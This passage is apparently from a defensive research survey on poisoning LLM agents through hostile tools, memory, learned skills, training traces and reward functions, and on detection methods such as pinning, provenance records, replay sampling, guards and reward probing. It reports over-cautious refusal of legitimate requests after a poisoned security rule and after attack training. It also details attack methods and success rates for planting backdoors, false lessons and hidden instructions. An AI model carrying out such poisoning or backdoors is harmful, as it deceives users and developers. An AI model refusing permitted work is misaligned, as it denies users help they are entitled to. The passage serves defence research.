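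Some agents also revise their skills after each use. According to Dash and colleagues, one such agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated and builds later versions around it. A harmful step could then become harder to remove each time it worked. Dash and colleagues tested behaviour in one later session, so they did not measure this effect.

### From storage to influence

A planted record does nothing unless the agent later finds it and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) splits an attack into writing, retrieval and use, all of which must succeed:

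chance of influence = chance of writing × chance of retrieval once written × chance of use once retrieved

If each of these is 60%, the attack works about 22% of the time.

The last factor can be very small. In a 2026 Stanford course project, a small model learned to plant false entries in the memory of a simulated finance assistant, such as a wrong figure for the user's rent. The assistant retrieved the false entry in 96.5% of 600 episodes but used it in only 8.83%, or about once in every eleven retrievals. The project tested only one 7-billion-parameter assistant, and the attacker wrote to the memory directly, which skips the first step. The assistant also had other information about the user that could contradict the false entry, whereas a coding agent that reads a package recommendation may have nothing to compare it with.

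Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. In each case, the agent met malicious or false text during an ordinary task. The researchers then inspected the agent's memory and gave it a related request in a new session. The table shows the averages over all kinds of attack and the results for one kind, in which the text only states a plausible falsehood.

| Measure | OpenClaw | HERMES |
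|---|---|---|
| All attacks: agent wrote the poison to memory | 34.3% | 66.7% |
| All attacks: written poison changed later behaviour | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Plausible falsehood: agent wrote it to memory | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| Plausible falsehood: written poison changed later behaviour | 5.9% | 42.1% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The plausible falsehood, which is the attack closest to a lookup tool's false recommendation, succeeds about 0.5% of the time against OpenClaw and 27% against HERMES.

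Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also reports high rates of both retrieval and use in tool-using personal assistants, so the student project's low figure can't be assumed to hold for other agents. That figure does show that the number of planted or retrieved records can greatly overstate an attack's effect.

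### True experiences and a false lesson

An agent can also learn a false lesson from accurate records. Suppose it handles 15 files from American offices and correctly reads the first number in each date as the month. If it then writes a skill for reading dates this way without limiting it to American files, it will misread dates in European files. Checking the 15 records for errors would not catch the problem.

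Attackers have a reason to work this way, because systems that write skills already reject much openly bad material. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) first tried two earlier attacks that put the unwanted behaviour directly into the agent's recorded experiences. In 36 attempts, the skill-writing systems rejected the behaviour 24 times, kept part of it 9 times and adopted it completely 3 times.

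Zhang and colleagues' attack uses real, successful runs. The attacker chooses 15 runs in which a certain behaviour was appropriate and attaches explanations that credit the success to that behaviour. The attacker cannot change the runs, their results or the finished skill. They tested the attack on two skill-writing systems and three kinds of task, and its success rate ranged from 17.9% to 95.7%. The abstract gives only the highest figure. In one setting, the agent's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 94% to 24%.

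In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) acted as ordinary users and submitted ten cases to an agent that reviews its past conversations and writes general rules. Each case described a problem, a solution and the disaster that would follow from handling the problem differently. In one, travellers ran into a hurricane and a blizzard because nobody had checked the weather. The agent concluded that it must check the forecast before any travel booking, and later did so before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. That check only added a tool call, but in medicine a similar rule led the agent to choose the most dangerous diagnosis over the most likely one.

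An agent using GPT-4o solved 82.6% of school mathematics problems without memory and 91.4% with ordinary memory. After the ten cases, it solved 40.3%. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 87.1% to 42.9%, and its average number of steps on tool-use tasks rose from 1.18 to 2.87. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 dropped from 98.9% to 28.6% in mathematics, but only from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable because they give the warnings more weight. GPT-4o was about twice as vulnerable as its smaller version in mathematics, which fits this explanation. The comparison with OpenClaw is harder to interpret because both the model and the agent around it differ.

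These two attacks require different checks. Every poisoned fine-tuning trace in *Malice in Agentland* contained a harmful step that a perfect filter could have found. SkillPoison's runs would all pass a perfect filter for failed tasks and wrong answers, because the mistake appears only when the agent turns the runs into a rule. The developer therefore also has to check where the rule stops being true.

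Experiments with existing filters support this. Wang and colleagues had a second model screen inputs and memories for falsehoods and harmful content. In mathematics, the screening reduced the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but reduced that of their own attack only from 59.1% to 40.3%. Of the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested without retraining, the best caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as commands to the agent, but 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information.

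Still, true experiences alone were rarely enough. When Wang and colleagues removed the invented disasters and kept the solutions, the attack's success rate in mathematics fell from 59.1% to 14.6%. Some of the cases the paper calls "locally correct" also fit that description only loosely. One medical example gives a wrong diagnosis before correcting it. In the sentence task above, removing the explanations from SkillPoison brought accuracy back to 96%, slightly higher than without an attack. Removing them made little difference on programming tasks, but the attack had done less damage there.

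Checking the commentary as well as the facts might therefore stop many of these attacks. A hostile lookup tool could put such commentary in its package usage notes, where praise and warnings are normal, but neither study tested this.

The attackers also controlled most or all of what the agent was learning from. On a task about recognising paraphrases, SkillPoison's success rate fell from 95.7% with 15 chosen runs to 73.5% with ten and 23.5% with five. Wang and colleagues found little effect when poisoned cases were a small part of the batch the agent reviewed, and the strongest effect when they made up the whole batch. An attack through a tool that the agent calls only occasionally would depend on the agent reviewing the affected tasks together.

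### Practice tasks that produce a backdoored skill

Some agents improve by practising. One model, the solver, attempts a set of tasks. A second model, the evolver, studies the attempts and updates the skills the solver will use next time. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in these skills by adding 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones.

Each poisoned task was an ordinary task with an added instruction to do something extra when a trigger was present. The solver followed the instruction, and the evolver processed 20 attempts with the same behavior and wrote it into a skill. The attacker could not edit the skills or the records of the attempts.

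In the first version of the attack, the solver added text chosen by the attacker and still answered correctly. With Kimi-K2.5, the backdoor worked on 79.6% of test tasks with the trigger, averaged over four skill-writing systems and three benchmarks. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger was 1.1 points lower than after clean practice. Each of the twelve combinations of system and benchmark has a success rate averaged over three runs, and five of these rates lie between 62% and 70%. For those five, the attack may have worked almost completely in two runs and failed in the third, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

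The second version made the solver give wrong answers. With the trigger present, the agent got wrong 80.0% of the table questions that it otherwise answered correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 54.1%. The attacker also supplied false reference answers, so the feedback marked wrong answers as right, much as a hostile test runner would. A developer could have caught this version by checking each reference answer, but that check would have missed the first version.

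Lin and colleagues also found that weaker attacks could get a rule stored without changing what the agent did. In one case the evolver wrote the rule into a skill, but the solver never loaded the skill. In another the solver loaded it and ignored the rule. One change to the poisoned tasks made the evolver write the rule 80% of the time, up from 40%, but the solver then stopped loading the skill altogether. The researchers overcame these failures by first testing their attacks on a copy of the system. Their attacker knew the practice tasks and how the agent updated its skills, and could add the trigger to later tasks.

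### A security rule learned from a real attack

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack that uses a defence's own learning against its users. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews what an agent has done, decides whether it was harmful, and writes a security rule to prevent a repeat.

In a simulated Slack workspace, the researchers hid an instruction in content that the agent retrieved with a tool. The agent followed the instruction and added an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this action as harmful, but it tended to write rules that treated membership changes themselves as dangerous, and the agent began to refuse them when its own user asked. A sound lesson would have been to ignore membership changes requested by outside content.

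In ten runs with five legitimate requests each, the agent completed all 50 requests under ordinary SED but only 18 after the poisoned episode. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. It still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have concluded that the defence worked and missed the drop in completed legitimate requests.

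One poisoned episode was enough to put the rule in the agent's memory, and further poisoned episodes did not broaden it. The rule stayed there as the agent handled later legitimate requests, of which it completed roughly 60% to 65%.

Two changes to the rule-writing step helped the agent complete more requests. Giving SED a similar legitimate request next to the attack raised the completion rate from 52% to 82%. When a program tested each proposed rule on newly generated legitimate requests and had SED narrow any that was too broad, the agent completed 88%. With a second model, gpt-oss-120b, the agent completed 72% with the first change, 60% with the second and 44% with neither. The agent still refused some requests because it applied correct rules too cautiously.

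The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored it in all 16 trials, so SED had nothing harmful to learn from. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted, but in a different set of trials. SED could also learn a restrictive rule without an attacker, because it sometimes mistook legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, for harmful ones.

Noor and Jiang also tried to fool SED's judge with tool output that falsely claimed a harmful action had succeeded. This failed in all ten cases because the judge based its verdict on the agent's actions rather than the tool's report. The result is encouraging, but ten cases is a small sample. A judge that was fooled one time in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time.

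### Which attacks came through a tool

| Study | What the attacker supplied | Did it arrive through tool output? |
|---|---|---|
| Noor and Jiang | An instruction hidden in retrieved content | Yes |
| Dash and colleagues | Malicious or false text in files, pages, messages and tool replies | In some cases; in others the researchers placed the text beside the user's request |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten cases submitted by a user | No |
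| Lin and colleagues | 20 practice tasks | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | A choice of 15 successful runs, with explanations | No |

The strongest evidence on over-generalised lessons therefore comes from attacks in which the attacker could submit cases or tasks, or choose what the agent learned from. A tool's owner usually can't do any of these. The attack that clearly came through a tool depended on prompt injection, which several recent models resisted. The test by Dash and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on plausible false information, and its outcome depended heavily on the agent's memory system.

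### Stored lessons compared with changed weights

Corruption in an agent's notes or in its weights can outlast the hostile tool. The rules that Wang and colleagues planted still affected 72% of tool-use tasks after 50 further queries, and the weight-based backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples. Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights, but the developer will probably keep the agent's notes and skills, since they are supposed to hold what the agent has learned.

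Stored lessons are much easier to inspect because they are text. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent deletes its own workspace. The audit starts from the tool call, finds the same deletion command in a stored memory, and traces that memory to outside content. The match is easy to see because the command is unusual and obviously dangerous. A note recommending a package for handling dates would look like any other note, and a reviewer would need to know something about the package to object to it.

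Deleting a bad note is easier than removing a learned behavior from a model's weights, but the developer still has to find everything that came from the note. The agent may have copied it into a summary, or used it to build a skill and perhaps revised that skill several times. Without a record of where each entry came from, the developer may have to discard good lessons along with the bad.

A backdoor in the weights affects everyone who uses the model. A note in one user's private memory may affect only that user, but Wang and colleagues assume a memory shared across separate sessions, where one bad lesson could affect many people. Skills can spread further, because an agent built on a different model can read the same text. Lin and colleagues found that poisoned tasks prepared with other models worked 84.6% of the time on average against an agent using Kimi-K2.5. They transferred the tasks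 rather than the finished skills, so they did not measure how well a poisoned skill works when moved from one agent to another.

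## Detecting a hostile tool and limiting what it teaches

A developer can delete a bad note or retrain a corrupted model only after noticing that something is wrong. Signs of a hostile tool may appear in the tool itself, in a single call to it, in a batch of training attempts or in the finished model. Early checks save the most work, because the developer has nothing to repair if a false reply never reaches training. Later checks can catch what earlier ones missed, but the developer may then have to repeat part of the training.

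### Fixing what the tool can return

The simplest precaution is to pin the tool, which means recording exactly which version a training run may use and refusing any other. The record has to depend on the program's contents. In the Trivy incident, attackers moved version tags to point to malicious code, so projects that specified a version by its tag received that code. A build system that compared cryptographic hashes would have rejected the altered component, because a hash is a short code calculated from every byte of a file and changes whenever the file does.

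Pinning detects any change to the program. It takes little work beyond reviewing updates, though the developer may miss a security fix. It doesn't help if the pinned version was already hostile, and it can't detect changes to a service that someone else runs, because the developer controls only the program that sends the queries. A pinned lookup tool would also pass on a newly published false package description.

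To prevent that, the developer can freeze the tool's data too. The search engine in *Search-R1*, for example, used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes POTEMKIN, a program for testing agents against false tool output. It returns search results from frozen snapshots so that changes in live sources don't affect the comparison. Freezing the data during training would force an attacker to choose every false answer in advance. The tool could no longer adapt to the agent or behave well only during inspections, and the developer could examine its data at any time.

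Some tools are too large or too private to copy, so the developer can store only their past replies. But an agent in training keeps making new queries that the stored replies don't cover. If the store covers 90% of queries and an attempt takes nine calls, only about 39% of attempts (0.9 to the ninth power) can run entirely on stored replies. Frozen data also goes out of date and preserves anything false it contained when it was copied.

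### Tracing and replaying calls

A provenance record links each tool reply to the tool's version, the time, the query, and every trace, reward or note that depends on the reply. If a developer learns that a tool was hostile for three hours last month, they can use the record to find which traces, rewards and notes to discard, though the record can't detect a hostile tool by itself.

The clean-up depends on how the agent learned. With supervised fine-tuning, the developer can drop the affected traces and train again. With reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, so the developer can't simply remove the effect of one bad attempt and has to return to a copy of the model saved before the first false reply. If the training system saves a copy every 100 steps and the first false reply came at step 640 of 2,000, the developer returns to step 600 and loses 1,400 steps of work.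 Without a record of when the false replies began, the only safe choice is to restart training from the beginning. For an agent that keeps notes, the record shows which summaries and skills came from a bad note.

The main drawbacks are the storage required and the work of keeping the links intact as data passes between systems. The record is also only as reliable as the program that writes it. A compromised gateway that both relays and logs replies can falsify the log, so a separate program should keep the record. Even an accurate record shows only where a reply came from. In March 2026, attackers used the LiteLLM project's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions, which therefore appeared to come from the real project.

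Developers can use these records to detect false replies through replay, which means sending an old query again and comparing the new reply with the recorded one. Replaying the query on the same tool exposes a tool that changes its answers, but misses one that gives the same false answer every time. Using an independent tool can expose both. Comparing replies from two tools works well for test runners, because the same program and tests should give the same result in a clean environment. It is much less reliable for search engines, since two of them often return different pages even when neither is hostile.

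### How many calls to check

Replaying every call would roughly double the cost of using the tool, so most developers would check only a sample. Suppose a share p of the tool's replies is false, and the developer checks a random share q of all replies against an independent source. Any one reply is both false and in the sample with probability pq. The chance of at least one catch in n calls is therefore

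1 − (1 − pq)^n

The table applies this to 4,000 calls.

| Share of replies that are false | Share the developer checks | Number of checks | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 40 | 86% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 40 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 600 | 95% |

An attacker who returns false replies less often is harder to catch, but also teaches the agent less. If the attacker needs k false replies and each reply is checked with probability q, all k escape the sample with probability (1 − q)^k, however many honest replies come in between. The direct attack in *Malice in Agentland* needed about 100 poisoned samples. All 100 false replies would escape 37% of the time if 1% of replies were checked, and 0.6% of the time if 5% were checked.

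A lookup tool usually needs many more false replies than that. If one in ten produces a usable trace, as in the earlier example, the attacker needs 1,000 false replies to plant 100 traces. Checking a random 1% of replies has about a 0.004% chance of missing all 1,000. Light checking is therefore a much better defence when most false replies fail to produce a usable trace than when all of them succeed.

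All of these figures apply only if the check detects every false answer it tests. If it detects only half of them, the 86% in the table falls to 63%. For a package recommendation, the developer may have no more reliable independent source to compare against, in which case checking will not help.

The tool must also be unable to tell which calls the developer will check. The developer can ensure this by replaying a call after the tool has answered it. Special test calls are less reliable because a hostile tool could recognise one and answer it correctly.

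The developer also has to sample calls individually at random rather than check a single block of time. Suppose the developer collects 4,000 calls at a steady rate over 60 hours, and the tool returns false output throughout three of those hours. Checking every call from one random hour would catch the attack 5% of the time. Checking the same number of calls chosen at random from the whole period would catch it about 97% of the time.

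Finally, someone has to act on what the checks find. If an honest tool makes mistakes in 2% of its replies, 40 checks have a 55% chance of finding at least one mistake even when there is no attacker. A developer who is used to such mistakes may dismiss a false reply from a hostile tool. It would help to investigate any mismatch that changed what the agent did, such as one that led it to install a package for the first time.

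### Whether agents notice false output

Developers would need fewer replays if agents noticed false output themselves. Zhan and colleagues tested whether they do by having POTEMKIN alter search results before they reached the agent. Five agents built on 2024 models used ten retrieved passages to judge whether factual claims were true. They gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time when no passages were false, 40.2% when one was, and 57.9% when five were. These figures exclude cases in which an agent declined to give a verdict.

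Neutral, factual wording misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal text full of citations (42.4%) or rumours (36.9%). A filter that looks for suspicious language would therefore miss the most effective falsehoods. Five newer models did better, but with five false passages in ten, they still gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, ranging from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

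In a second test, agents followed references between scientific papers, and POTEMKIN inserted fake papers that cited one another in a loop. The newer agents entered the loop in 72.7% of runs. Zhan and colleagues found that results on one test barely predicted results on the other, so an agent that resists false facts may still follow false leads.

Low failure rates in such tests can be misleading, because an agent that had learned to avoid its tools would also have a low rate. Llama-3-70B entered the loop in only 5.6% of runs, but it retrieved a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of its 450 runs. It entered the loop in seven of those eight.

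*Trust No Tool* tests guards, which decide whether an agent's next tool call may go ahead. Each of its 1,970 test cases contains three trial calls to a tool, followed by a final call that is either harmful or safe. The table shows the two mistakes a guard can make, which are allowing a harmful call and blocking a safe one.

| Guard | Harmful calls accepted | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ToolShield, GuardAgent and a simple model judge | 100% | 0% |
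| GPT-5.4 as judge | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| Trained scorer, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Trained scorer, unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% |

The trained scorer is a language model fine-tuned on a summary of the trial calls and the proposed final call. Removing the history of trial calls from a version built on Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of safe calls it rejected from 18.8% to 89.0%. The existing guards may be better than the first row suggests. On the unfamiliar tools, ToolShield accepted 8.3% of harmful calls and rejected 26.7% of safe ones, which is not much worse than the trained scorer.

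The scorer relies on clues in the history, such as warnings and mismatched identifiers. In the paper's worked example, two of the three trial calls reported that a checksum had changed. A tool that left no such clues would be harder to catch. The trial calls also take time, and only one or two of them gave guards little information.

A false package recommendation may be even harder for a guard to detect. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses the term "value attack" for an attack that leaves the agent's action unchanged but replaces a value in it, such as a package index or the recipient of a message. The coding agent should be installing a package, so a guard that judges only the kind of action would approve the installation.

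These tests kept the agents' weights fixed, so they measured how often false output misleads a deployed agent, not what training on that output would teach it, which would also depend on the verifier. An agent that believes a false reply 40% of the time might learn to distrust the tool if an honest verifier fails those attempts, while an agent that believes it 1% of the time could still learn the wrong behaviour if a hostile verifier rewards those few attempts.

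### Calibrating trust in a tool

Agents also make the opposite mistake and ignore tools that are right. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models that solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the interpreter's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every model and problem set, the model had rejected a correct interpreter result in at least 15% of the wrong answers.

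Their method estimates how confident the model was in the code it sent to the interpreter. It takes the probability of the most likely token at each position and calculates the geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down more than they would an ordinary average. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62. If the score is above a threshold, the system prompts the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider its reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models and required no further training.

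This score measures the model's confidence in its own code, not whether the interpreter returns true results. With a hostile interpreter, the system would direct the model to accept a false result whenever the model was confident in its code. The reported gains were measured with a working interpreter, so they don't show how the system would perform with a hostile one. To calibrate trust in a tool that may be hostile, a developer needs evidence about the tool, such as how often its replies passed a replay check.

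### Training an agent to distrust hostile output

If the reward accurately reflects success, reinforcement learning can teach an agent to distrust a tool. Suppose the coding agent solves 60% of its tasks without the lookup tool. When it relies on the tool, it succeeds if the reply is true and fails if the reply is false. If 95% of replies are true during training, the agent succeeds more often by relying on the tool, so it learns to do that even when a reply is false. If the developer makes half of the replies false, relying on the tool succeeds only 50% of the time and the agent learns to ignore it. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, that habit would later leave the agent's success rate 35 percentage points lower than if it relied on the tool. To learn anything better than always trusting or always ignoring the tool, the agent needs some way to tell false replies from true ones.

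Hidden instructions are one such sign, and the next two studies trained agents to resist them. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, labelled each training example by whether the user's request and the tool's reply were harmless. If the reply was malicious, the agent earned a reward only for warning the user, asking for confirmation and respecting the answer. If both the request and the reply were harmless, it earned a reward only for calling the tool without asking, which discouraged it from stopping to ask every time.

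On the researchers' own test of malicious tools, the score rose from 0 to 92.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters and to 94.6 for one with 14 billion. Results were less consistent on InjecAgent, a public test on which lower scores are better. The smaller model's score improved only from 36.8 to 28.3, and the larger model's from 12.4 to 3.0. Training the larger model only against malicious users worsened its InjecAgent score to 51.4, so resistance to one source of attack evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

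The training also hurt ordinary tool use more than the abstract suggests. On BFCL, a public test of this skill, the larger model's score fell from 95.5 to 67.3. The smaller model lost only 4 points, but both models lost more than 20 on a version of the test called BFCL-Live.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether collecting more attacks makes this kind of training more effective. They used two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to generate hidden instructions that hijacked an agent on 560 practice tasks. For Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained models to resist each collection, including a third from their own system, PIPETTE, and then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks, so lower is better.

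| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but with 40 tasks, a difference of 2.5 points is a single task. Only the first row shows a large gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* also points out that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

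A larger collection does not seem to be harmful in itself, because PIPETTE's collections were the largest for both models and gave the best protection every time. He and colleagues attribute much of the difference to variety. RL-Hammer and PISmith kept rewording a few successful tricks, while PIPETTE received an extra reward for finding a different one. But the collections also differed in size and sampling, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

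Training on attacks can also make an agent too cautious. In the reinforcement learning runs, an attempt earned a reward only if the agent finished the user's task without following the hidden instruction. An agent that stopped therefore earned zero, the same as one that an attacker had hijacked. After training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, the Llama model completed 26% to 30% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. After supervised fine-tuning, it completed 15% to 16%.

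PIPETTE's full training method avoids this loss by also scoring single tokens. It compares how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the hidden instruction with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. With this training, the Llama model completed 41% of ordinary tasks. The method also trains the agent to check before each tool call whether it serves the user's request. Tool output may supply information for that request but may not set a new goal. This rule blocks many hijackings, but it lets through a false package recommendation, which counts as information for the requested task.

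These methods work because the developer planted the hostile replies and knows where they are. They can prepare an agent for a hostile tool but cannot detect a hostile tool already in use during training. A teacher model prepared this way would probably produce fewer harmful traces in an attack like the one in *Malice in Agentland*, although neither study tested that.

### Probing a reward function

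Sometimes the developer cannot inspect the verifier at all, as when a company trains models for customers who supply the tasks and the reward function. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer could use such a service to remove a model's safety training for as little as $20. Training GPT-OSS-20B with a reward function that favoured harmful answers raised its average harmfulness score on one public test from 5.3 to 53.0.

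Their defence, Bait, probes the reward function while training is running. Before training starts, the company prepares a second model that gives harmful answers. On about half of the training steps, it replaces 6 of the 24 responses in a group with answers from this model. The customer's reward function scores all 24 without being told which ones are planted. The company then calculates

reward divergence = mean reward of planted responses − mean reward of the rest

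Suppose the planted answers average 8 points and the rest average 1. The divergence is +7, which suggests that the function rewards harm. The company then reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so training discourages the answers that the customer wanted to encourage. The company also leaves the planted answers out of the update.

In the main experiment, the harmfulness score was 28.6 after the attack without Bait and 6.8 with it, about the same as before training. The model still learned its ordinary task. Bait increased training time by 3.8% and graphics memory by 46.7%, because the second model has to stay loaded. It worked less well with a simulated shop, where it reduced the score from 61.1 to 22.0 and results varied widely between runs.

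Bait raised many false alarms early in training, on up to 75% of harmless groups. These did little damage because most responses scored zero at that stage, and reversing equal rewards leaves every advantage at zero. An attacker who knew about the defence and adjusted the rewards got about 30% of groups past it, but the adjustments also spoiled the signal the attacker needed, so the model did not become more harmful. When each group had one planted response instead of six, the same attacker raised the harmfulness score from 6.1 to 13.7.

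Huang and colleagues tested only reward functions that favour harmful answers, but the same idea could in principle expose a compromised test runner. The developer would mix programs known to be right or wrong with the model's own and check the runner's verdicts on the known ones. This would quickly expose a runner that passes everything or reverses its verdicts at random. It would also expose one that rejects correct programs unless they use the attacker's package, as long as some of the correct planted programs don't use it.

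Planted programs would not expose a runner that judges most programs correctly but passes wrong ones that import a particular package, unless a planted program happened to import it. Bait works because the company knows in advance what harmful answers look like, but this developer does not know which package to include in the planted programs.

The best probes may therefore be the model's own recent attempts, because they contain whatever the runner has begun to reward. The developer can have a trusted runner score a sample of them. If only 2% of attempts show the rewarded behaviour, a sample of 100 can miss it. Once the behaviour has spread to 20% of attempts, a sample of 20 will contain at least one about 99% of the time. Because this method may not detect the behaviour until it has spread, a developer who uses it should save copies of the model often enough to be able to return to one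 from before the damage.

If a probe exposes a hostile test runner, a better response than reversing the rewards would be to discard the affected groups or have a trusted runner score them again. Reversing the rewards would be wrong because most of the hostile runner's verdicts may be correct.

### Patterns in a training batch

Developers can also look for signs of an attack in the training logs, which takes few resources. For example, they can list features of each attempt, such as the packages it imports and the servers it contacts, and compare the pass rates of attempts with and without each feature. They should compare attempts at the same task, because a package that agents use mainly on easy tasks would otherwise appear to cause success.

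Suppose 80 of 4,000 attempts import a certain package, and 25% of all attempts pass. The pass rate of a group of 80 would typically vary by about 5 points by chance. If a hostile test runner passes 60% of the attempts with the package, the difference is about seven times the typical variation, which is obvious to anyone who checks this package. If the runner passes only 35%, the difference is about twice the typical variation, and a developer who compares 1,000 features would expect about 20 to show a difference that large by chance. The weaker attack is harder to find, but it gives the package a smaller advantage, so training spreads the package more slowly.

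A good package also helps programs pass, so a high pass rate doesn't prove an attack. The developer can use the comparison only to decide what to investigate. It could miss a hostile lookup tool if the attacker's package is exactly as good as the alternatives.

Changes over time are another sign. A developer could list behaviours that were rare at the start of training and have spread quickly, then check whether anything in the tasks explains them. Comparing the training reward with scores from a trusted verifier on separate tasks can reveal a reward that rises without real improvement. This comparison would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary scores unchanged, as most of the planted backdoors did. Filters that inspect the attempts have a similar weakness. Blagoev and colleagues' judge models never stopped the needlessly long answers, because those answers were correct.

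### Testing the finished model

As a last check before release, the developer can run the finished model on the same tasks with the suspect tool, with a trusted substitute and with no tool, and compare its behaviour. Behaviour that appears only with the suspect tool will probably stop when the developer disconnects that tool. If a behaviour appears in all three settings but was absent before training, it is now stored in the model's weights. It may still be harmless, since training is supposed to change the model.

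A backdoor is harder to find because most tests will not contain its trigger. Suppose 2% of the test tasks contain the trigger and the backdoor works half the time. There is then a 63% chance that the harmful action will appear at least once in 100 tests, and someone still has to recognise it as harmful. If none of the tests contains the trigger, running more of them will not reveal the backdoor.

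Testing on many different tasks is better than repeating a few. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained on poisoned web text, the rare-string trigger produced the harmful command in 1.8% of single attempts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, 32 attempts per prompt would have produced the command at least once on about 44% of prompts. The command actually appeared on only 10.5% of prompts, so it was concentrated in a small share of them. A developer who chose other prompts could have repeated them many times without seeing it.

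Provenance records can narrow the search for triggers. If the developer suspects a particular tool, the candidate triggers include its recorded replies and the kinds of task in which the agent called it. The developer can present both to the finished model and compare its actions with those of an earlier copy. This takes far less work than guessing triggers at random, but it works only if the developer kept the records and suspects the right tool.

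Automated searches for harmful inputs can help too, but the results depend heavily on the search program. In tests by He and colleagues, one program hijacked the unprotected GPT-OSS-20B on 50% of tasks and another on 92.5%. Those programs improved their attacks by measuring how close each attempt came to success. A backdoor may give no such feedback until the input contains the trigger, so a search that works well for prompt injection could miss it. Detectors that examine the model's internals can be used without knowing the trigger, but the one that Boisvert and colleagues tested also flagged nearly every harmless task.

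If the stakes justify the cost, the developer can train a second model on the same tasks with an independent tool and compare the two models. This can reveal a difference even if the developer doesn't know the trigger's purpose, but only on inputs the developer thinks to test. It also roughly doubles the cost of training. Two runs can differ by chance, so the developer may need several runs with each tool before blaming the original one.
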